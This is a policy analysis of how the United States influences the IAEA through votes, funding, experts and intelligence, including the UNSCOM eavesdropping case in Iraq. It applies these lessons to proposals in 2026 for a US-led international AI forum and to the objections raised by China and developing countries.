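NAM did not vote as a bloc either time. Only Venezuela voted against the first resolution, and only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against the second. Even if all NAM members had voted no and no other votes had changed, the resolutions would have passed, by 17 to 14 and 19 to 16. Russia and China mattered more. They abstained in 2005, after Western governments had dropped a demand for immediate referral, and voted yes in 2006, once the Security Council's permanent members had agreed that the Council would not act before March.

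Some developing countries bargained over their votes. Egypt supported the 2006 resolution after its sponsors added a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States had resisted that wording because it implicitly referred to Israel.

American pressure is easiest to see in India's case. In July 2005 President Bush promised to seek an exception that would let India buy nuclear technology although it had never joined the NPT. Congress had to change the law first. That September Tom Lantos, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, warned that ignoring American concerns about Iran would hurt India badly. India voted with the United States against Iran. Before the second vote, the American ambassador in Delhi, David Mulford, said publicly that the nuclear deal would fail in Congress if India did not support the resolution. India's government objected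 to the remark but again voted with the United States. Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official at the time, said in 2007 that the votes had been "coerced".

India's stated reasons were that it did not want another nuclear-armed state in its region and that it wanted the IAEA to investigate the Pakistani network through which Iran had obtained enrichment technology. These reasons were probably sincere, but Pakistan, South Africa and most other NAM members on the Board abstained in September, and India might well have done the same without the nuclear deal at stake. By February even Russia and China were in favour, so India could easily have voted yes then without any pressure.

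Both resolutions would have passed without India's vote. But India's support was valuable to Washington because India had helped to found NAM and had criticised discriminatory controls since Bhabha's day. Its vote made it harder for Iran to present the case as a Western campaign against developing countries.

In September 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status must accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. Developing countries that had given up the option of nuclear weapons by joining the NPT still had to follow that rule. The IAEA's Board had approved a separate inspection agreement for India by consensus that August, so the developing countries on the Board did not block it.

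## How UN and IAEA inspectors depend on national experts and intelligence

The IAEA's Board needs evidence to find that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, and inspectors can't collect all of it themselves. The IAEA has no spies or satellites and does little research of its own. Governments fill these gaps, the United States more than any other, which gives Washington influence that doesn't depend on votes or dues. The worst known abuse of such dependence happened at the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s.

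### Why inspectors need help

The IAEA relies on national experts partly because its money is limited. In 2022 its safeguards budget had to cover more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 188 countries. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO, explains that members have mostly kept the regular budget flat since the 1980s, apart from increases for inflation. Members also think the IAEA should use new technology rather than invent it, so national laboratories do most of the research.

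Expertise is also scarce. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led the Iraq commission until 1997, recalls in Krasno's interview *Rolf Ekeus* (1998) that six or seven countries provided almost all the biological weapons experts he recruited as inspectors, and that nuclear weapons specialists could come only from the five recognised nuclear powers. China refused to lend missile experts because it wanted to protect its own programme. Half joking, Ekéus also asked governments thought to have secret nuclear weapons for specialists, and they replied that they had none.

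Inspectors also need to know where to look. In routine work they compare a country's records with what they count, weigh and photograph on site, but those records won't include a secret plant. In Iraq, inspectors had relied throughout on leads such as a satellite photograph or a defector's tip, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992).

An AI agency would need such leads too, because a government that hid a data centre would leave it out of its declarations.

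### The US Support Program

The United States set up its Support Program to IAEA Safeguards in 1977. It was the first of its kind, and by January 2024 another 22 countries and the European Commission had one. These programmes pay for equipment, training, laboratory analysis and specialists. Germany's, for example, trains inspectors to work at uranium enrichment plants.

The IAEA publishes its priorities every two years and sends governments specific requests, which it calls tasks. In Washington, officials from the Departments of Energy, State and Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide which to accept. The work can take years. In 2007 the IAEA proposed a machine that could check cylinders of uranium without an inspector present. Two American laboratories developed the measuring methods, the IAEA formally asked for a prototype in 2013, and one of the laboratories delivered it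 in 2022.

A cost-free expert is a specialist who works in the IAEA's secretariat while a member state pays all or part of the cost. The IAEA usually uses them because it has nobody with the right skills or can't afford one. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose staff administer the programme for American experts, the State Department advances the money to the IAEA, which then pays them. The posts last between one and seven years. In 2022 members' voluntary contributions paid for 35 of these experts in safeguards and for 24 junior officers, who did work such as analysing countries' nuclear industries and evaluating data.

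| Funding related to safeguards, 2022 | Millions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Regular budget for safeguards, all members | 160.6 |
| Voluntary cash, all members | 27.4 |
| Voluntary cash, United States only | 17.6 |
| US goods and services given to the IAEA | 13.1 |
| US spending at home that may help safeguards | 103.4 |

The United States gave $30.7 million in cash, goods and services for safeguards, equal to about a fifth of the regular safeguards budget, and also paid a quarter of the IAEA's dues. If its dues covered the same proportion of safeguards as of other work, the country provided roughly a third of the known resources for safeguards. Its true share was lower because the known total leaves out the goods and services that other members give, whose value nobody adds up.

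The United States was working on 105 of the 410 tasks under way in 2022. The European Commission had 35, France 29, Britain 28, Russia 12 and China three.

US donations to the IAEA look more like ordinary influence than capture. The agency pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries only from dues, so the United States can't fund extra inspections in Iran or stop paying for those in Japan. Most of what US donations do fund is useful everywhere, since a better camera works as well in a Brazilian plant as in a Japanese one.

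GAO reports that IAEA officials consider each member's interests when deciding what to ask it for, so American priorities could still affect the work. There is no public list of the requests they decided not to make.

### How intelligence reaches the IAEA

Governments also give the IAEA secret information about other countries. Hans Blix, who ran the agency from 1981 to 1997, said it wanted intelligence from several sources because some of what it received was disinformation. According to International Information Programs, a US government news service, the agency also had to keep the material secure, or governments would hold back their best information. Inspectors compare a tip with the country's declarations, satellite images and their own measurements. They may then ask the country to explain or to let them visit.

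In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Inspectors took samples, and laboratories, including an American one, found signs that it had separated plutonium several times. The samples gave independent grounds for suspicion, but the inspectors learned where to look from American satellite images, which appeared to show that North Korea had disguised two nuclear waste storage sites. Blix asked to inspect the sites, and in February 1993 the Board's members looked at the images in a closed meeting. North Korea refused to open the sites, objecting that the IAEA was relying on a hostile country's intelligence. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

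The IAEA had more trouble checking documents about Iran. In 2005 American officials showed it material that they said came from an Iranian laptop, describing work on a missile warhead and on explosives suited to a nuclear bomb. Iran called the documents forgeries, but it could not examine much of the material because the suppliers would not let the IAEA hand over copies. By 2011 the agency had information from more than ten countries and from its own investigations, and judged it credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. This supported the main accusation, but Iran had spent much of the decade answering claims based on documents it was not allowed to read, which would be unfair to an innocent country.

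The IAEA exposed a forgery in 2003. In January, President Bush had cited the British government in saying that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA asked the United States for its evidence and received copies of letters about a supposed uranium sale by Niger. Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's work on Iraq, found mistakes within hours, partly by searching the internet. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic.

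Britain maintained that it had other evidence for its claim, but the letters were forged. The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks later anyway. *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, published by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, describes the whole case for the invasion as resting on scraps of unreliable information. The IAEA could correct the record on the letters because it obtained the letters themselves. It could have done much less with a summary that left out the names and dates.

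### Secrecy brings more tips, but suppliers choose them

A government that catches another one cheating may keep quiet, because revealing what it knows could also reveal how it found out. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that an agency able to keep secrets can solve this problem. A government can show the agency a satellite photograph in confidence. The agency then sends inspectors, and other countries learn what the inspectors found without learning how detailed the satellite's images are.

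Carnegie and Carson collected data on the intelligence that governments had given the IAEA and compared it with the full record of nuclear proliferation. They found that once the IAEA got better at protecting secrets, governments shared more, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. It is hard to be sure that better protection was the cause, because the IAEA began to change its methods after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, which itself gave governments a good reason to share more.

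One objection to relying on national intelligence is that the states supplying it can decide where the agency looks. Carnegie and Carson accept that sharing intelligence gives well-informed states a "subtle form of influence". In *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, they also argue that governments trying to enforce rules publicise violations selectively, because exposing too many would make other countries see cheating as common and more threatening.

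States that supply intelligence can also choose when to share it. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, but the United States waited until April 2008 to tell the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor. ElBaradei complained that inspectors should have had the information before the attack, when they could have checked it. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at the site, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

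A tip from a rival state can lead to a correct finding, but selective tips can still bias which countries an agency investigates. If the United States reported only its adversaries' secret sites, the agency could make only true findings and still overlook American allies. The IAEA can reduce this risk by buying commercial satellite images and taking samples in every country. An AI agency might benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China, since each would have reason to report the other's hidden data centres. But the agency might investigate smaller countries' sites only when one of the two wanted it to.

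### UNSCOM and the eavesdropping in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise the disarmament, with the IAEA in charge of the nuclear part. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM, expected a short technical job because Iraq could sell oil freely again once it had disarmed. But within months it was clear that Iraq was hiding much of what it had.

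UNSCOM had few permanent staff and borrowed many of its experts from governments. Ekéus told Scoblic and Rice (2000), in *Shifting Priorities*, that this arrangement was meant to avoid a lasting bureaucracy. He says in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000) that the experts signed contracts to report only to him. UNSCOM also leased an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, which flew over Iraq once or twice a week. The pilot was American but formally under UNSCOM's command.

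When Ekéus first asked governments for intelligence, only the United States answered. He told Krasno that much of the early information from governments was "colored" by their wish to send inspectors in a certain direction. More governments contributed as UNSCOM showed that it could keep secrets. Ekéus thought his staff eventually knew more about Iraq's weapons than any intelligence service, because they could combine small pieces of information from many sources with what they saw themselves.

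Iraqi officials were eavesdropping on UNSCOM's inspectors and moving equipment out of their way, so UNSCOM began to listen to Iraqi radio traffic. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial receivers into Iraq, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings, according to the Washington Post article *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). The units that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings revealed how his security services worked. This reportedly helped the United States choose targets when it and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998.

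The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed listening equipment, but said that UNSCOM had asked for it and that UN resolutions called for such help. American officials gave the parts of the recordings that concerned weapons to Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekéus, and his American deputy, and kept other material, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. This arrangement would have been risky even if everyone had acted in good faith, because the US government held the full recordings and decided what the inspectors needed to know.

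In March 1999 the Washington Post reported a second operation. American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi factories to its Baghdad office, and had allegedly hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that this operation was worse than the earlier one, since UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing about it and the information had no connection with banned weapons. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed.

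Ekéus denied knowing of any such operation. He said in 2000 that the listening he had approved was multinational and not led by an American. He did not know whether the secret operation had happened, but said that if it had, it was "stupid beyond belief", partly because it let Russia and others attack UNSCOM. Two years later he was more critical, telling Swedish Radio that the United States and other countries had manipulated the inspections and that the Americans had tried to find out where Saddam Hussein was, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002).

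Butler gave a fuller defence to Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*. He laughed at the idea that Washington had co-opted him and said that in 1998 he had cut back the use of governments' intelligence, refusing some proposals that might have compromised UNSCOM. He knew that some of his staff were reporting to their own governments, but said he did not mean Americans. He admitted that somebody might have added "an extra circuit" to UNSCOM's equipment without his knowledge.

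Butler's admission is damaging because, if he is right, the head of the inspectorate could not rely on his staff's contracts or be sure what his own equipment did. But the evidence that the United States exploited UNSCOM is stronger than the evidence that it captured UNSCOM's decisions. Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, and inspectors would have searched for them even if the United States had had no interest in Saddam Hussein's bodyguards.

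Iraq had stopped the inspectors' searches in August 1998 and their monitoring in October, and they left just before the December bombing. The disclosures did not cause Iraq to expel them, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December.

### New rules for UNMOVIC

Blix led the new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* explains that its staff were UN employees and that the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from governments. The Security Council wanted recruits from as many countries as possible. Arms Control Today's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* reports that Blix meant to phase out the borrowing of experts.

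Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence, and its staff could ask them to clarify a tip, but the flow of intelligence had to be "one-way only", according to Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*. Under such a rule, a government that never hears what became of its tips has less reason to send more. Even with the rule, detecting a hidden antenna takes independent engineers who can open the equipment.

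Ekéus doubted that the staffing change mattered much, since UNSCOM's borrowed experts had signed the same obligations as other UN field staff. But under the new rule, inspectors no longer depended on their governments for their pay. Copying this rule would be expensive for an AI agency, because companies pay leading AI researchers far more than the UN pays even its highest-paid staff.

UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq between November 2002 and March 2003. Its head, Hans Blix, later said that his teams had visited about three dozen sites suggested by intelligence agencies and found anything relevant at only three, none of it a weapon of mass destruction. The United States wanted stronger evidence against Iraq than UNMOVIC provided. The inspectors therefore kept their independence on the question that mattered most to their most powerful supplier of intelligence, although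 the American government could still ignore their findings.

### Iran since June 2025

On 31 May 2025 Rafael Grossi reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, as part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against Iran since 2005. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June.

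Iran accused the IAEA of preparing the way for the attacks, and its parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation. *The Watchdog on a Leash*, published by the TRT World Research Centre, the research arm of Turkey's state broadcaster, calls the agency's conclusions a principal basis for the attacks and notes that they closely matched Israeli and American statements. Grossi replied that nobody could believe an IAEA report had caused the war, and that the report's contents were not new. After the bombing began, he also said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon.

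There is good evidence that the Board's finding did not cause the attack, although the attack came after it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first planned the attack for April 2025, before the IAEA's report existed. Israel may still have timed the attack to follow the Board's vote, which gave it a useful argument.

The finding is also weak evidence of American capture. The United States sponsored the resolution with Britain, France and Germany, but it would have passed by 18 to 3 without the American vote. The three European governments had their own reason to want it, since their power to restore UN sanctions on Iran would expire that October.

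Intelligence influenced where inspectors looked. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and Netanyahu publicly urged inspectors to visit a warehouse in the Turquzabad district. Israel has never joined the NPT, so it helped choose the target of an investigation that it could not have faced itself. But inspectors found traces of uranium at the warehouse in 2019, which Iran never explained to the IAEA's satisfaction, and the site became one of the three places in Grossi's report.

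Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, draws a different lesson from the crisis in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He thinks almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and Iran was bombed anyway. He also points out that inspectors can measure enriched uranium much more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a weapon, a question on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed. An AI agency might likewise be able to count the largest data centres but not know whether a company had quietly switched off a safety feature.

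Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites later in 2025, but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a longer war, in which nuclear sites were hit again. In November Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

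Iran says that inspections can't resume while President Trump is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect. Grossi, who needs American, Russian and Chinese consent for the UN post he is seeking, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Both positions have some merit, because the attacks led to the loss of access but Iran has still not accounted for material it promised to let inspectors check.

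By the IAEA's last estimate, that material includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors should normally verify it every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. They also don't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the first attack began.

The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained about the offer to the IAEA and asked the agency to keep its work confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). As long as Iran keeps inspectors out, the IAEA will have to rely more on satellite images and on information from governments. The best-informed of these are probably the United States and Israel, which bombed the nuclear sites.

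## The US-led AI forum proposed in 2026, and Chinese and Global South objections

The IAEA came to depend on American experts and satellites, although no rule put the United States in charge. OpenAI has proposed an AI body that the United States would lead openly. Its executives described two versions in 2026, one with China as a member and one that would offer access to AI in return for following rules. The US government has so far shown little interest in leading such a body. China objects to exclusive clubs, and many developing countries want to help write the rules.

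### Two versions of the proposal

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" in an interview with Axios (2024), so that a democratic vision of AI would prevail over an authoritarian one. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, made a more specific proposal on 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. He suggested a global body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared it to the IAEA and said it could be built by connecting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models,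 with the safety institutes that other governments are setting up.

Altman raised the idea of an international forum on 17 June, at a G7 lunch in France with Trump and other leaders. By then the membership seemed narrower, as Lehane told reporters that the forum would be for "the different democratic countries". He also said that its standards could be a path to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), which reported both remarks. Five days earlier, the US government had cut off foreign access to two of the most capable models.

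Altman set out his version in the Financial Times on 1 July, proposing a US-led forum that would set standards and analyse AI's capabilities and risks. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) quotes his description of a forum that also "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part. Altman also wanted the forum to restrain the AI companies, as a "governance mechanism over the labs", according to *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

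It is unclear whether China could join Altman's forum. He cited the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union built together. But two weeks later Lehane described a framework "grounded in a democratic vision for AI", which suggests that China would not be invited. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial rules and includes China.

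### What the United States would control

The table compares the two proposals, as reported, with the five channels of influence, and adds access to AI itself.

| Channel | Lehane, May 2026 | Altman, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes and vetoes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Money | Not specified | Not specified |
| Leadership and staff | "Led by" the US, undefined | "US-led", undefined |
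| Technical help | CAISI, linked to other institutes | Expert analysis, source not specified |
| Headquarters | Not specified | Not specified |
| Access to AI | Not specified | For those who take part and follow the rules |

"US-led" could mean that an American chairs the meetings, or that the United States appoints the director and can veto decisions. A chair with no other powers might give the United States little more influence than it would already have as the biggest member. The right to appoint the director would let it avoid disputes like the one it had over ElBaradei.

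Lehane's version would give the United States most control over the testing. OpenAI also wants Washington to require government researchers to test the most advanced models in a classified setting. Other members couldn't check a classified result, so they would have to trust a US summary of how an American model performed.

CAISI is also easy for the White House to control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that in April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. If an international body had relied on those evaluations, the US could have cut off its evidence with a single instruction, without a vote by other members. Linking CAISI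 to strong institutes elsewhere would reduce this risk, provided the companies let all of them test the same models.

Altman's version resembles Eisenhower's original offer of nuclear material to countries that accepted controls. Homi Bhabha objected that those controls would fall mainly on countries that needed the supply, and the same objection applies here. Losing access to American models would hurt Kenya but hardly affect the United States, whose companies make them. It would not discipline those companies either, so the forum needs a different penalty if it is to govern them.

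Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests following the example of finance, where countries that ignore international standards against money laundering risk a blacklisting that damages their access to markets. Governments could similarly bar companies from selling AI models that do not meet the forum's standards. The United States would then have to accept that a forum it led might shut an American company out of Europe or India.

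Someone must also decide whether a member has followed the rules and earned access. A broad group of members could make that decision and control access jointly. If the United States made it instead, the forum would be carrying out American export policy under an international name.

The United States would have an advantage before the forum opened. Lehane wants American states to pass matching safety laws, Congress to turn these into a national standard, and the United States to promote that standard internationally. The other members would start from a text that American legislators had written and American companies had helped shape.

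OpenAI has commercial reasons to want a single standard, which would cost it less to meet than dozens of national ones. Lehane also wants a "US-led democratic AI stack", which in practice means allied governments and companies using American products. These interests don't make the proposal bad, but a government invited to join would reasonably ask how much of it is meant to improve safety and how much to sell American products.

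### The US government's refusal

At the New Delhi summit where Altman called for an AI agency like the IAEA, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he associated global governance with bureaucracy and central control, and warned that governments could use safety as an excuse for tyranny.

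Kratsios had taken a similar position at the Security Council in September 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* describes that speech as a sharp break with earlier American policy. The first Trump administration had endorsed AI principles drawn up by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Biden administration had led a General Assembly resolution on AI.

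Other officials were more open to cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. Later that month he offered other governments "innovation sovereignty", meaning partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

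The Security Council discussed the risks of frontier AI on 23 September, at a meeting convened by France. Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and a system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted ways for states to assess and verify models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He also told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, 2026).

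American officials object to international AI rules because they think the rules would slow American companies down, and because they fear that rivals would shape them. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that Chinese companies had tried to influence standards on facial recognition and surveillance. A US-led forum with only allies in it would address the fear about rivals, but not the concern about slowing companies down. Washington's refusal of a UN agency therefore doesn't prove that it would refuse a forum it led, though Kratsios gave Altman's idea no support in September.

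On present policy, the United States is more likely to stay out of an AI agency than to capture it. A non-member can't vote, choose the director or place its officials in senior posts, but it can still make narrow deals outside the agency. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions a limited agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, which needed only China's consent and no new institution.

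American policy has changed before and may change again. If other countries had set up an agency without the United States by then, a later administration could demand its own terms for joining. The members would be in a stronger position if the charter already set the terms for late entry.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States would lose less influence than most countries by staying out of an agency, because American companies supply much of what the others want. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. A state that controls a central point in a network, such as a payment system, can cut others off from it or watch what passes through without needing an organisation's permission.

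The United States has used chips this way for years, most of all against China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted every country into one of three groups. Close allies would have been free to buy advanced AI chips, most countries would have faced limits, and adversaries would have been barred from buying them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

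In June 2026 the government applied the same kind of control to models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes a letter that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent to Anthropic on 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

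Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of one technique, which turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

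The government restored access for Americans first, letting Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies in late June. Fable returned worldwide on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Lutnick wrote that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

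The order's definition of who needed a licence is its most worrying part for an international agency. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but under the order Anthropic would have needed American permission to let the institute's British staff continue. Most inspectors at an international agency would also be foreign persons under American law, so a similar order could stop them from testing a model just when they had reason to worry about it.

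There is no sign that the United States was trying to get anything from other governments. The stated reason was security, and Rasser notes that some would call the order retaliation against Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. The episode shows what Washington can do to foreign users, but it isn't evidence that Washington has used this power to influence an international body.

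The power also has limits. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces the order to the Commerce Department's authority to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, which the department has often used for chips bound for China. Extending it to every foreigner was unprecedented. When a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

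Repeating a ban that takes a product away from Americans would also harm the United States. The Asia Society's analysts think the order may have led companies and governments to consider open-source models from China. Once a company has downloaded such a model, no government can switch it off from abroad. A threat to withdraw American models becomes weaker as these alternatives become more capable.

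Lehane referred to "continued access" five days after the order, which suggests that OpenAI saw the forum partly as protection against such shutdowns. The forum would protect members only if it bound the United States, because a country could follow all of its rules and still lose access overnight through an American export order. The charter could require Washington to give members notice and reasons before cutting them off, and to keep testing open to the agency's staff during any ban, but the present administration would then be giving up a power it has only just claimed.

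### China's objections

The Chinese government argues that the United States has a record of turning shared institutions and technologies to its own advantage. The foreign ministry made this general argument in *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), citing the IMF's weighted votes and 85% rule as an example of American "institutional hegemony". It also cited US sanctions and restrictions on Chinese technology companies.

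China's statements on AI repeat parts of this argument without always naming the United States. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. A year later, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. According to Xinhua, he criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries.

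The IMF is a good example for China to cite because China's share of votes there is far below its share of the world economy. But other countries besides the United States also benefit from the current vote shares, so the shares are weaker evidence of American control.

Sanctions and export controls prove less than Chinese officials imply. As national measures, they show how the United States uses its own power, not how it would behave under an agency's rules. But sanctions have also affected a shared institution, SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between the world's banks. In November 2018 it suspended several Iranian banks after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, although the European Union opposed them. SWIFT's member banks depended on access to the US financial system. An AI agency in Geneva that relied on American chips and models might face similar pressure.

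Chinese scholars have made a different case for international governance. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Security Council in July 2023 that the UN must play a central role. China's government holds the same position, but Zeng argued for it mainly on the basis of AI's dangers. In September 2024 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, signed a statement in Venice with Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers. They proposed that each state set up an AI safety authority and that an international body bring these authorities together.

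The Venice plan is close to Lehane's. Both would link national safety bodies and include China, but Lehane's adds American leadership, which the scholars did not ask for. This suggests that some Chinese experts might accept the structure of his proposal if, for example, the leadership rotated, though the Chinese government might not.

Americans usually reply that the official critique serves China's interests. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a chance to reduce the American lead in AI and gain influence while the United States withdraws. Rules made by consensus would dilute American power. An end to "technological barriers" would let Chinese companies buy the chips they most need, and the right to choose an AI supplier would help them sell their models.

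Beijing also uses its control of supplies. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers everywhere need for magnets and electronics. It calls the UN the main channel, but Fu promoted China's own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which is not part of the UN, in the same speech.

All of this is a good reason to doubt that China would run an AI body more fairly, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the United States. A government can describe a rival's misuse of power accurately even if its motive is to gain that power itself. Other countries may conclude that neither state should lead the agency, and several came close to saying so at the UN in September.

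### What developing countries asked for

In the General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the West and China, and their positions differ.

At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a few countries or companies could use safety as a reason to control who gets the technology. His warning also fits Altman's forum, though he was not talking about it, because the forum would decide who had followed the rules and could have the models.

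Barbados was more concerned with who writes the rules. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". A forum in which the United States and a few allies agreed on standards before inviting others to join would not meet this condition, even if the standards were excellent. Opening an agency to all 193 UN members would give every state that opportunity, but would make agreement much harder.

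South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules". He linked this to the continent's minerals and its wish to process more of them at home. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, made a similar link. Minerals could give African countries bargaining power, but only if they acted together, and buyers can sometimes switch suppliers or materials.

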